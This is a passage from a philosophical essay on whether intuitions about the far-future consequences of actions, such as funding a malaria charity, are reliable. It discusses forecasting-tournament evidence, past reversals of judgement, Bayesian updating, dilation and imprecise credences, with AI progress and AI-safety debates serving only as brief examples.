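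These results support part of what Lewis says. People can judge which of two policies will do more good on a familiar measure, at least over a short time. Over five years or more, their advantage over a simple rule becomes doubtful, and no trial has lasted long enough to test judgments about what longtermists call the far future.

### A tournament about humanity's long-term risks

One group of forecasters has made both short-term predictions and estimates of risks over a century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 172 questions covered threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence.

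The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports scores for the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The gap between the median tournament participant and the public was about as large as the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles of a group.

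Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The median of everyone's forecasts did better. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

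The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Lewis could say that this doesn't matter, because his argument only requires people to beat chance, not to beat a trend. But the donor has no trend in the world's total value to follow. If much of forecasters' success on short-term questions comes from noticing trends, that part of their success would not carry over to the far future.

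Forecasters also erred in the same direction within a subject. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of progress in AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

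The superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median estimate had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million. Assuming that forecasters always expect too much change, or always too little, would therefore not correct these forecasts.

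These errors partly support DiGiovanni's view that intuitions fail when people meet unfamiliar mechanisms. AI was changing quickly, and the people with the best general forecasting records predicted its progress less accurately than specialists did. But the four AI questions were closely related, so one misjudgement about the pace of progress could explain all the errors. The errors show that skilled people can be wrong together about something new, but not how often this happens.

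The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had given noticeably higher or lower estimates, a donor might have had some reason to move towards those estimates.

This is weaker evidence against Lewis than it may seem. With only 38 questions over three years, luck could have strongly affected who scored well. Even if skill carries over to the long term, a test of this size might miss it. The institute expects more questions to have answers in 2030, including some that will show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

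### Where the far future may be different

DiGiovanni credits Clifton with the main points of his reply to Lewis. DiGiovanni accepts that the forecasting record should raise people's expectations of how precisely intuition captures complex information. But he thinks the record provides very little evidence about whether anyone can compare the total consequences of two actions.

One of his reasons is that the far future may involve mechanisms that differ in kind from familiar ones. A forecaster who has never studied Portuguese politics still knows what a parliament is and how often governments fall, so she can treat Portugal as another example of something she understands. Nobody has similar examples of how civilisations that spread across space treat each other, or how much the digital minds in them can suffer.

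Lewis suggests people may not need to understand these details. Engineers can predict that a plane will fly without tracking every molecule of air, and there may similarly be "levers on the future" that usually make it better when people pull them in the right direction. He thinks economic growth in poorer countries may be one. But engineers learned to predict flight by building planes and seeing which ones flew. People would have to work out which way to pull any lever on the far future without ever having seen the result.

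DiGiovanni also points out that a political forecast concerns one event, while an action's expected value combines many estimates, and small imprecisions in each can add up to a large one. Suppose the donor's best estimates are that bed nets will do 100 units of good through some long-run effects and 60 units of harm through others. If both estimates are accurate to within 10%, the good is at least 90 and the harm at most 66, so the nets are worth having.

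Now suppose that each figure is the product of five separate factors, such as the effect of lower mortality on births and the effect of births on invention. If she can estimate each factor only to within 10%, the good could be anywhere from 59 to 161 units and the harm from 35 to 97. The total could then be anywhere from −38 to +126, so she can't rank the two options, though she could if each figure depended on only one such factor.

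Whether this reply works depends on what the ranges mean. If each 10% is random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, the errors will partly cancel, and the donor should still expect the nets to do more good than harm. She would reach −38 only if every error made the result worse. The calculation leaves the sign open only if she has no justified way to say which values within the ranges are more likely. The reply therefore explains how imprecision could grow, but it does not show that her credences have to be imprecise.

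DiGiovanni's other reason concerns rare events. The actions that matter most to longtermists have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe and perhaps a tiny chance of causing one. His example is campaigning for a safety test for AI systems, which might stop a dangerous AI from taking over or might somehow help it do so. The campaign could be very good if it has a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a takeover and a two-in-a-million chance of helping to cause one, and very bad if those chances are reversed.

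DiGiovanni knows of no evidence that anyone can estimate such small probabilities precisely, and he cites Goodwin and Wright (2010) on the limits of forecasting methods for rare events. Good Brier scores would not show this ability either. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, a forecaster who says "one in a thousand" is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but her expected score is only about 0.000001 worse. In Tetlock's long-range study, forecasters had to round any chance below 10% up to 10% or down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero.

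A donor doesn't always need to know the small probabilities themselves, though. On any given night a smoke alarm has only a tiny chance of making a difference to a family, and few people could estimate that chance to within a factor of ten. They still know that if the alarm makes a difference, it will probably help. They compare the chance that it helps with the chance that it harms, given that it does one or the other, and these chances may be 99% and 1%.

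She could make the same kind of comparison for the AI campaign by assuming that it either prevents or causes a takeover, and asking which is more likely. Chances of three in a million for preventing one and two in a million for causing one then become 60% and 40%, which is a much more familiar kind of judgement. But people can judge smoke alarms confidently this way because they know how fires and alarms work. For the campaign, they would need to know how a safety test affects companies, governments and future AI systems. So the rarity of the outcomes is less of an obstacle than the lack of understanding that DiGiovanni describes in his first reply.

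### Whether failure to transfer follows

None of these replies shows that forecasting skill disappears when people forecast the far future. Unfamiliar mechanisms might still resemble familiar ones in the respects that matter, and some of the donor's estimates might be good enough to settle the sign. DiGiovanni grants in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that a good argument about two particular actions could overturn his general claim, but he thinks it would face a high burden of proof.

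Lewis would object that he needs much less than proof that forecasting skill carries over. He says that consequentialists should act on the balance of probabilities, and that withholding judgement does worse if their guesses tend "to any degree" towards the truth. Suppose the skill of Otis's experts carries over to long-run effects either completely, giving a reliability of 0.65, or not at all, giving 0.5. If there is any chance that it carries over, the donor's expected reliability is above 0.5, even if she does not know what that chance is.

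This works only if the donor's intuition has a reliability of 0.5 when her skill doesn't carry over. Skilled forecasters in the tournament were badly wrong about AI, all in the same direction. Her intuition about the far future could be wrong in a similar way, which might lower its reliability to 0.4. She would then do better than chance only if the probability that her skill carries over were above 40%, since 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5.

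If she can justify placing that probability only somewhere between 20% and 70%, her expected reliability lies between 0.45 and 0.575, and she cannot tell whether she does better or worse than chance. To answer DiGiovanni, Lewis would have to show either that transfer is more likely than this or that errors about the far future do not usually point the wrong way. The forecasting records provide some evidence about transfer over periods of up to 25 years. They also show that people share errors in particular subjects, but not which way such errors would point when people compare the total effects of their actions.

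## Past reversals in judgements of large-scale effects

If people have often changed their minds about whether something was good for the world, their present opinions may be just as likely to change. Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning a pessimistic induction. Scientists have abandoned many theories that once seemed secure, so they may abandon today's as well. DiGiovanni argues similarly that longtermists lack a record of consistent success, with examples from the Middle Ages to the present.

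### Longtermists in the Middle Ages

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) imagine medieval people trying to improve the far future several centuries before modern science. These people would probably not have thought of the benefits of science, so they would have missed the enormous value of bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward. They might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, which looks badly mistaken today. We may likewise be missing valuable options or pursuing mistaken ones.

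Greaves and MacAskill raise unawareness of relevant possibilities as an objection to their own view, but conclude that it does not call for a different way of making decisions. They compare failing to think of a possibility with lacking evidence about which possibility is real. Either can lead to a bad outcome, but the decision may still have been rational at the time. A person can also include a "catchall" in her calculations for everything she has not thought of. And even if the best option has never occurred to her, she can be right about the options she knows. Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness should affect the probabilities people use, but think their own estimates are reasonable after allowing for it.

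A medieval longtermist could have reasoned well from what he knew and still made the world worse, so the point about rationality does not help someone who wants to know whether her intuitions track the truth. The point about unknown options explains why missing the value of science need not have mattered to his other judgements, but it does not excuse the violence, because he knew about that option and misjudged it.

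A different problem is that someone has to give the catchall a value. Suppose the medieval longtermist gives a 30% probability to the futures he can describe, in which spreading Christianity is 10 units better than doing nothing, and 70% to the catchall. If he values the two options equally in the catchall, spreading Christianity is 3 units better in expectation. If he can say only that the difference there is between −10 and +10, the expected difference is between −4 and +10, and he cannot rank the options. DiGiovanni raises the underlying objection in his 2026 summary, arguing that people facing ordinary uncertainty can at least specify the outcomes they are weighing.

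The example is weak historical evidence, because Greaves and MacAskill invented these longtermists to illustrate a problem and describe only what such people might have done.

### Two modern cases

DiGiovanni's modern cases concern real efforts, such as early warnings that advanced AI could be dangerous. The people who gave these warnings presumably thought that raising awareness was clearly good, but they may also have convinced ambitious people that AI was worth building. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the AI company DeepMind, told Yascha Mounk in an interview that its two scientific founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on safety.

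DiGiovanni cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Habryka says, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), that ideas about AI safety and the communities around them played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world without these companies. DiGiovanni also cites Alex Turner's worry that writing about hostile AI has entered the text AI systems learn from. DiGiovanni thinks such harms could easily outweigh the benefits if making AI safe is harder than making it powerful and attracts fewer people.

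For this to be a true reversal, the warnings must have sped up AI, the extra speed must have been bad, and the harm must have outweighed any good the warnings did. People dispute all three claims. A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees a good argument that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. Habryka says he is "quite uncertain" whether the world would be better without the companies. Marginal Revolution gives his remarks "a different valence", congratulating the movement on its influence.

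*What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI safety research, describes how work meant to make AI systems do what people intend ended up making them more powerful. Its author says his main point is not that he is confident faster progress was bad. Anyone who blames early warnings about AI for the existence of AI companies should also credit those warnings for the researchers who now work on AI's risks, many of whom might otherwise have done something else.

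DiGiovanni's other case is faster technological progress, which has generally been good for people. Faster progress would look bad if its main effect now were to bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. But he cites work by Nick Beckstead, and by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, for the possibility that it reduces the risk of extinction after all. Beckstead found that whether it does is highly sensitive to quantities that are very hard to estimate.

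A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose dangers unrelated to AI carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and advanced AI would end them. Developing it ten years earlier would avoid a risk of about 1%. Faster progress would therefore reduce the total risk if ten fewer years of preparation raised the risk of extinction from AI by half a percentage point, but increase it if they raised that risk by two points. Few people could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth.

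This case also makes the medieval one less clear. Greaves and MacAskill treat earlier scientific and industrial revolutions as the opportunity that medieval longtermists overlooked, but earlier revolutions would presumably have brought AI earlier too. If faster progress turns out to be harmful, we have been judging those longtermists by a mistaken standard.

### Changes of sign, size and scale

DiGiovanni counts both reversals of sign, where an action that seemed good comes to seem bad, and discoveries that an action's benefits are smaller than people thought. He considers the latter more common. Although a smaller benefit is still a benefit, he gives two ways in which these discoveries can also change the sign.

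The expected benefit of an action may shrink until it no longer outweighs the known harms. People who want the United States to develop advanced AI before China have long accepted that a race could make both sides less careful. Some of them have recently become less sure that an American project would be much better than a Chinese one. If the estimated value of winning falls from 10 units to 4 while the estimated harm from racing stays at 6, a net benefit of 4 becomes a net harm of 2.

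An action may also displace something else. Suppose a researcher works on a project estimated to be worth 10 units, and draws a colleague away from one worth 9. By these estimates, she has added 1 unit overall. If her project turns out to be worth only 8, her decision has left the world 1 unit worse off, even though the project itself does good.

Discovering a larger scale of consequences is a different kind of case. DiGiovanni describes someone who starts out excited about reducing global poverty, then considers that farmed animals outnumber people, that wild animals outnumber farmed animals, and that far more beings may live in the far future than are alive now. Some people go on to consider beings elsewhere in the multiverse. At each step, the person finds that their earlier judgement left out most of what matters.

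None of these steps shows that the earlier judgement was wrong. A donor who learns about far-future effects after giving to the malaria charity discovers that her evidence covered only a small part of the question, not that bed nets do harm. If the larger effects are unrelated to the ones she judged, her choice is as good as a coin toss. That is a reason to discount her intuition, but not to suspect that it favours the worse option. Only reversals of sign, where effects judged good turn out to be bad or vice versa, could suggest that. Counting other kinds of discovery alongside them makes the evidence for systematic error look stronger than it is.

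### A skewed sample of considerations

DiGiovanni describes biases in how people come across hypotheses, and these can lead more directly to systematic error. Interesting hypotheses may come to mind first, for example. The interests of a movement's founders also influence what later members read and discuss, and people may adopt a view because others already hold it.

A small sample of considerations produces random errors, while a skewed sample can produce errors in one direction. Suppose 100 equally weighty considerations bear on a project, with 40 in its favour and 60 against, so that it does harm overall. If a donor has a one in five chance of finding each consideration, she will find on average 8 in favour and 12 against. She may be unlucky and find mostly favourable ones, but the longer she searches, the more likely she is to reach the right answer.

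Now suppose she notices 30% of the favourable considerations and only 10% of the unfavourable ones, perhaps because she enjoys thinking about how the project could succeed. She will find on average 12 in favour and 6 against. If she searches longer and notices twice as many of each, she will have 24 in favour and 12 against, and will probably be more confident in the wrong answer.

This requires a link between what makes a consideration easy to notice and which side it supports. If interesting hypotheses are as likely to favour a project as to count against it, a donor who prefers them will have a smaller sample of considerations, but not a skewed one. DiGiovanni's examples make such a link plausible, but he does not measure it. Nobody has a full list of the considerations that bear on the far future, so nobody can check which ones people tend to miss.

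DiGiovanni's account also gives some reason to doubt his own list of reversals. It is surprising to discover that a well-meant action backfires, and people who enjoy surprising arguments will look for more such cases. A community that admires these discoveries might collect a long list of them even if most well-meant actions turned out well.

### What can be inferred from reversals

People notice and discuss reversals, but seldom remark on judgements that have stayed the same, such as the view that vaccinating people against smallpox was a good idea. Another judgement that held up comes from the contributor who doubted that the safety movement had much effect on AI. He had thought it ludicrous to expect human-level AI by 2047, but now believes that the safety community was right about the pace of progress and, if anything, too cautious. These successes concern human health and the course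 of a technology, so they don't show that anyone can judge total consequences. But a fair record of judgements about large-scale effects would include the stable ones as well as the reversed ones.

A list of reversed judgements gives no error rate unless we also know how many judgements were not reversed. Ten reversals could be half of 20 judgements or 1% of 1,000, so looking only at reversals can make errors seem more common than they are. The record can also make errors seem less common than they are, because some mistaken judgements may never have been discovered.

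Counting a reversal as an error also means trusting the later judgement over the earlier one. If each judgement is right with probability *r* and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), which is 48% whether *r* is 0.6 or 0.4. Reversals would therefore be equally frequent whether people's judgements were slightly better or slightly worse than a coin toss.

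If we knew that later judgements were right 90% of the time, we could tell whether earlier judgements had a reliability of 0.6 or 0.4, because people would reverse 42% of them in the first case and 58% in the second. But today's judgements are the latest we have, so this assumption would give the donor a reason to trust her own.

DiGiovanni could reply that he doesn't need to know which judgement is right. If an earlier and a later judgement about the same choice point in opposite directions, exactly one of them is wrong, unless the options are equally good. This is correct, and it limits how reliable such judgements can be. If people reversed 48% of them, the earlier and later judgements taken together would be right between 24% and 76% of the time. That would rule out great skill but leave open whether people do better than chance. Nobody has measured how often people reverse judgements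 of this kind.

DiGiovanni concedes that disagreement about how to extrapolate from past discoveries of harm rests partly on differing intuitions, which people find hard to spell out. He suggests it could help to compare fields by how often people have discovered crucial considerations (ones that overturn earlier conclusions) and to see which forecasting methods stay accurate where such discoveries are common. To learn how often judgements fail, researchers would have to choose which judgements to study before knowing which had lasted.

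These cases don't give an error rate, but they are a reason to expect further surprises. People who thought carefully about AI later found serious objections to what they had done, and longtermists have no list of confirmed successes at the same scale to set against this. A donor should therefore take seriously the chance that something she has not thought of would reverse her view of the malaria charity. If she can only place this chance between 20% and 60%, her present view is between 40% and 80% reliable. Past reversals are a good reason to put the chance well above zero, but to decide whether the range should extend past 50%, she would also need evidence about how skewed her sample of considerations is, and in which direction.

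## How to weigh an intuition of unknown reliability

A donor who knows all this still has her intuition about the malaria charity and must decide how much weight to give it. If she knows how reliable it is, she can use probability theory to combine it with what she already believes. DiGiovanni and his critics disagree about what she should do when she doesn't know.

Suppose she is choosing between two funding proposals, one of which is better for the world in the long run. She hasn't read either, and an assistant has tossed a coin to decide which to label A, so her credence that A is better is 0.5. She then reads both, and her intuition favours A. Let *r* be the reliability of her intuition, and assume that it is the same whichever proposal is better. Her intuition then had probability *r* of favouring A if A is better, and 1 − *r* if B is better.

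Statisticians call her credence before she consults her intuition the prior, and her credence afterwards the posterior. If the prior is *p*, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior as

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

With a prior of 0.5, this is simply *r*. An intuition with a reliability of 0.55 leaves her 55% confident that A is better.

She may not know *r* exactly, but this need not matter. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.60, its mean is 0.525, and so is her posterior. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes a similar case, which she credits to the philosopher James Joyce. A fair coin decides whether someone receives an urn of blue balls or an urn of red ones. Without knowing which urn they have, they know the chance of drawing a blue ball is either 1 or 0, but their credence in blue should still be exactly 0.5. Someone can therefore be uncertain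 about a chance and still have a precise credence. If the donor has a definite mean for *r* above 0.5, she should favour A, if only slightly.

If she cannot justify a single mean and can say only that it lies between 0.45 and 0.60, her posterior also lies between 0.45 and 0.60, and she cannot say which proposal is more likely to be better.

### When a truth-tracking intuition settles nothing

An intuition can fail to decide a choice even when its reliability is known. Nobody tossed a coin to label the malaria charity and Make-A-Wish, and the donor can't weigh the arguments for one against the arguments for the other. Suppose these arguments leave her with a prior between 0.3 and 0.7 that the malaria charity is better. Suppose she also knows that her intuition, which favours the malaria charity, has a reliability of exactly 0.55.

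Applying Bayes' theorem to each end of the range gives a posterior between about 0.34 and 0.74. Her intuition has moved the whole range towards the malaria charity, but the range still includes values on both sides of 0.5. For the whole range to be above 0.5, the intuition's reliability would have to be more than 0.7. In general, it has to exceed 1 minus the lowest value in the prior range.

So an intuition can track the truth without changing the decision. A donor who first used averaging to bring her prior to 0.5 would end up at 0.55 and choose the malaria charity.

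More intuitions of the same quality would help her. If five people, each judging independently with a reliability of 0.55, all favoured the malaria charity, her range would run from about 0.54 to 0.86, and she could prefer it. Four people would not quite be enough. But this depends on knowing that each of them does better than chance. If their reliability might be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.60, her range would be about 0.14 to 0.95 even if all five agreed.

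### Evidence that makes an opinion less precise

In the earlier example of the two proposals, the coin toss gives the donor a prior of exactly 0.5, and her reliability lies between 0.45 and 0.60. Her credence in A spreads to between 0.45 and 0.60 if her intuition favours A, and to between 0.40 and 0.55 if it favours B. So she knows before she reads the proposals that her credence will become less precise whichever one her intuition favours.

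Philosophers call this dilation. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler point out that it conflicts with a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good that, under certain assumptions, free information is worth having. They ask whether someone who expects dilation should refuse to learn an experiment's result for free, or even pay not to hear it.

Suppose the donor has 100 units of long-run value at stake either way, and a sponsor has promised to add 2 units to whichever proposal the coin labels A. Before reading the proposals, she should choose A, which has an expected advantage of 2 units. After reading them, A's expected advantage lies between −8 and +22 if her intuition favours A, and between −18 and +12 if it favours B. Both ranges include zero, so she can no longer rank the proposals.

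In the committee comparison, each member has one exact set of probabilities. A member who puts the intuition's reliability at 0.60 wants her to read the proposals and follow her intuition. A member who puts it at 0.45 wants her to read them and do the opposite. Members who put it between 0.49 and 0.51 would ignore her intuition and take the 2 units. So none of them thinks that reading does any harm, and most think it would help. The problem arises because they disagree about how to use what she learns.

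The philosopher Roger White published the best-known objection to dilation in 2010. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, White takes a claim you know nothing about. He writes either the claim or its denial, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. He hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, which lands with the claim facing up. The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true.

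Before the toss, your credence in heads was 0.5. If your credence in the claim covers everything from 0 to 1, your credence in heads must now cover that range too, and it would have done so even if the denial had landed face up. White finds this absurd because seeing a sentence you know nothing about doesn't seem to tell you anything about whether the coin landed heads.

The donor's case has the same structure. When her intuition favours A, A is better if and only if her intuition is right, so her credence that A is better has to match her credence that her intuition is right. This makes dilation look less strange, because if she can't say whether to trust her intuition and has nothing else to go on, she can't say whether A is better.

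White's objection also relies on Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which your present credences should match the credences you expect to have later. If you know that your credence in heads will cover the whole range whatever you see, the principle seems to require that it cover the whole range now. But the coin is fair, so your present credence should be 0.5.

According to the encyclopedia, Joyce replies that every member of the committee obeys the principle. The member who puts the donor's reliability at 0.60 will have a credence in A of 0.60 if the donor's intuition favours A and 0.40 if it favours B. Each is equally likely, so the average is 0.5, the member's starting credence. The member who puts the reliability at 0.45 will move to 0.45 or 0.55, which also average 0.5.

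The donor's beliefs depend on which proposal her intuition favours, even when the range of her credences does not. If her reliability were between 0.40 and 0.60, her credence in A would cover that range in both cases. But the members of her set of credences that are near 0.60 in one case would be near 0.40 in the other.

Topey does not accept the reply in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. He argues that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle, so defenders of the account must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept precise credences in White's case.

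But accepting a precise credence in such a case wouldn't show that the donor's intuition is better than chance. The natural precise credence in a claim you know nothing about is 0.5. If she knew nothing about whether to trust her intuition, the same reasoning would set its reliability at 0.5, which would make it worthless as evidence. She would need a positive reason to set it higher.

Pedersen and Wheeler point out an often overlooked condition: dilation can occur only if the evidence leaves open some dependence between the two things. If the donor knew that her intuition was independent of which proposal is better, its reliability would be exactly 0.5, and consulting it would not change her credence. This will matter for the argument from lack of access, because a complete lack of access would seem to guarantee independence.

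### Asking a thousand people

The majority view of many people with weak intuitions can be more reliable than one person's intuition. Suppose 1,001 judges choose between A and B independently, each with a reliability of 0.52. On average about 521 of them choose correctly, and their majority is right about 90% of the time.

But if each judge's reliability is 0.48, the majority is right only about 10% of the time. Pooling removes random errors, so it strengthens whatever tendency the judges share. A donor who knows only that their reliability lies between 0.48 and 0.52 has little uncertainty about how reliable one judge is but a great deal about how reliable the majority is, and asking more people increases that uncertainty.

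The size of the majority might help her. If about 60% of the judges choose A, then either A is better and their reliability is about 0.60, or B is better and their reliability is about 0.40. She could conclude that A is better if she had good grounds for ruling out a reliability below 0.45, but the vote itself doesn't provide them.

She would also need to know that the judges were independent. If every judge copied the same source, asking 1,001 of them would be no better than asking one.

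### Whether uncertainty must have an average

DiGiovanni's opponents can accept all these calculations but still deny that anyone ends up with a range of probabilities. Lewis argues that people nearly always have some sense of which probabilities are more plausible than others. For example, he might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70%, but find one of these more reasonable. He would rather combine such impressions into a single distribution, however imperfectly, than keep a set of probabilities that often gives no answer.

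Lewis also dislikes how much power such a set gives its most unusual members. He calls rules such as maximality "radically anti-majoritarian" because one dissenting member is enough to prevent a ranking. He thinks this is the wrong standard for someone who wants to know which option is better on balance.

His view leads to an argument about reliability. Let *a* be the probability that the donor's intuition tracks the truth with a reliability of 0.6, and *b* the probability that it points away from the truth with a reliability of 0.4. Otherwise its reliability is 0.5, which makes it worthless. Its mean reliability is then 0.5 + 0.1(*a* − *b*), which is above 0.5 whenever *a* is greater than *b*. If the donor has some reason to think her intuition tracks the truth, and no particular reason to think it does the opposite, it seems she should put *a* above *b*.

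This wouldn't make her confident. Lewis accepts that people are deeply uncertain about long-run effects, but he expresses this uncertainty by calling their credences fragile, meaning that further thought would probably change them. For example, a precise reasoner might give a 0.5 chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and to one that nobody has ever tossed. If she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, seeing the next toss land heads would raise her credence in heads on the following toss to about 0.505 for the first coin and 0.67 for the second. Lewis thinks a donor with a fragile credence of 0.52 should usually investigate further, but should follow that credence if she has to choose at once.

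He also objects that people with imprecise credences may be unable to learn. Rinard shows this with an urn in which either every marble is green or only a tenth of them are. If someone has no idea which is true, her credence that they are all green might start out spanning the whole range between 0 and 1. Even after four billion green draws, with each marble returned to the urn, it would still span that range. For any number in the range, one of her starting credences was low enough that the draws would have raised it only to that number.

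The problem largely disappears if the original range is slightly narrower. With a range of 0.01 to 0.99, four green draws would raise the bottom of the range to about 0.99, because each draw multiplies the odds by ten. Rinard argues that the widest ranges are never justified. If you have no idea what colours are in an urn, you should still be less confident of drawing a green marble from it than from an urn you know to contain only green ones. Having no evidence is a reason to be far from certain, so the range should exclude some numbers from the start.

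The same point applies to the donor's reliability. She has never seen how the far future turns out, but she can surely rule out that her intuition about it is right 99% of the time. She can also rule out 1%, because being wrong that often would take almost as much knowledge as being nearly always right.

Lewis worries more about ranges with a few stubborn members than about the widest ranges. Suppose several studies, and then a systematic review, found that saving lives with bed nets increased the population. A committee member who started at 1% would need seven independent results, each doubling the odds, to pass 50%. Lewis thinks it would be hard to justify excluding such a member from a donor's committee. For most questions about the far future, the donor can expect much weaker evidence than these studies, so she might never reach a view.

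This is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that a view would be justified. The green marbles are strong evidence because everyone knows how likely each draw is under either hypothesis. For intuitions about the far future, the equivalent would be a series of judgements known to be right or wrong. Even a short series would soon narrow a moderately wide range for the donor's reliability. Without one, a precise donor wouldn't learn much about her reliability either, though she would start with a number.

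### Elga's pair of bets

Elga also defends precision, but his argument uses bets and does not assume that uncertainty about reliability has an average. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow covers everything from 10% to 80%, and you care only about money. Someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other, and tells you about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

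Someone with a precise credence would accept bet A if she put the chance of rain below 60% and bet B if she put it above 40%, so she would always accept at least one. But if your credence ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Under the maximality rule, you may reject each bet when you consider it on its own, so you could reject both, even though accepting both would have earned you $5 whatever the weather. Elga concludes that no perfectly rational person would reject both bets, and that no acceptable rule for choosing with imprecise credences can explain why.

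One way to avoid the problem is to treat a range as if it were its midpoint, here 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could require someone to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. DiGiovanni could say much the same to anyone who keeps imprecise credences but averages them for every decision.

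Elga also rejects rules that make the second choice depend on the first. Suppose Sally, who cares only about money, has just rejected bet A. Accepting or rejecting bet B has the same financial results for her as if nobody had offered her bet A, so he sees no reason why rationality should now require her to accept bet B.

DiGiovanni denies that a choice has to be judged in isolation from earlier choices. He favours Wlodek Rabinowicz's principle of wise choice, which he thinks allows people with incomplete preferences to avoid sure losses. The donor with the sponsor's 2 units could use a similar principle. Before she reads the proposals, she can see that choosing B regardless of her intuition would do 2 units worse in expectation than always choosing A. She can therefore reject that plan, even though choosing B would be permissible after either intuition.

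Others have also replied to Elga. The encyclopedia reports that several philosophers found a rule for imprecise credences that forbids rejecting both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in a correction to his paper. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that rules permitting a person to reject both can be legitimate. They also argue that if Elga's reasoning worked, it would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids Elga's conclusion by treating imprecision as a kind of vagueness. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) argues that choices made over time are evidence for the claims that motivate imprecise credences.

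Even if Elga is right, his argument gives the donor no reason to follow her intuition. He says that the same evidence may permit more than one precise credence. Two donors with the same intuition could then put its reliability at 0.55 and 0.49, and both would pass his test but choose different proposals. To show that intuitions are always worth something, someone has to explain why every reasonable credence is above 0.5, and the two bets have no bearing on that.

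His conclusion is also about perfectly rational people. One of Clifton's readers suggests that the rest of us should try to approximate them. DiGiovanni replies that, even if ideal reasoners had to have precise credences, this wouldn't tell us what ours should be. An appendix to his essay, written almost entirely by Clifton, gives reasons to doubt that even ideal reasoners have a single right answer. For instance, they might all prefer simpler theories, but it can be unclear which of two theories is simpler or how much the difference should count.

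### Judging precise credences by their results

Lewis would rather settle the matter by results than by imagining ideal reasoners. His forecasting record shows that people who give exact numbers on difficult political questions do better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that giving a range differs from picking a number at random, so beating random guesses doesn't show that exact numbers are better than ranges.

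The two are also hard to score fairly. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that people expect their best score only when they report what they believe. Someone who is 70% confident expects a score of 0.21 if she says "70%", and a worse score of 0.25 if she says "50%" or "90%". In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a mathematical result to argue that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise credences.

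They direct this against Joyce, who wants to judge credences by how close they are to the truth and also to allow imprecise ones, and they conclude that he can't do both. But their result is also a problem for Lewis. He can compare the scores of two people who give exact numbers and point out that someone with a wide range failed to take a good bet, but he can't use an ordinary accuracy score to show that she should have replaced her range with a number, because no such score would reward her for reporting the range honestly.

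### Which average to take

Lewis admits that indeterminacy would be reasonable for someone who had no sense of which probabilities in her set were more plausible. DiGiovanni's reply about higher-order weights suggests he thinks people are often close to this position. There is usually more than one way to give every probability the same weight, so equal weighting may not be neutral.

Suppose, as before, that the donor's intuition is right on 80% of ordinary problems and 20% of misleading ones. A problem misleads her only if the considerations she has come across are skewed and she fails to allow for this. For simplicity, assume these two conditions are independent and each has probability *u*, so a fraction *u*² of her problems are misleading. Her reliability is then 0.8 − 0.6*u*². If *u* could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, her reliability could be anything from 0.65 down to 0.314.

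| What she averages | Midpoint | Reliability at that midpoint | Share of the range where reliability exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance *u* | 0.7 | 0.506 | 52% |
| Her reliability | 0.482 | 0.482 | 45% |

She should follow her intuition if she takes the midpoint of *u*, but do the opposite if she takes the midpoint of her reliability, and she has no evidence about which quantity to treat evenly. The last column also raises a difficulty for Lewis's complaint about dissenters. The majority of a committee can't overrule a minority until someone decides how to count its members, and here that decision determines which side has the majority.

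She could give equal weight to both methods, but this is another choice, and she could have included many more methods. DiGiovanni also thinks averaging loses information. If her set of probabilities already describes everything she believes, replacing it with one number hides that she had no good reason to choose that number.

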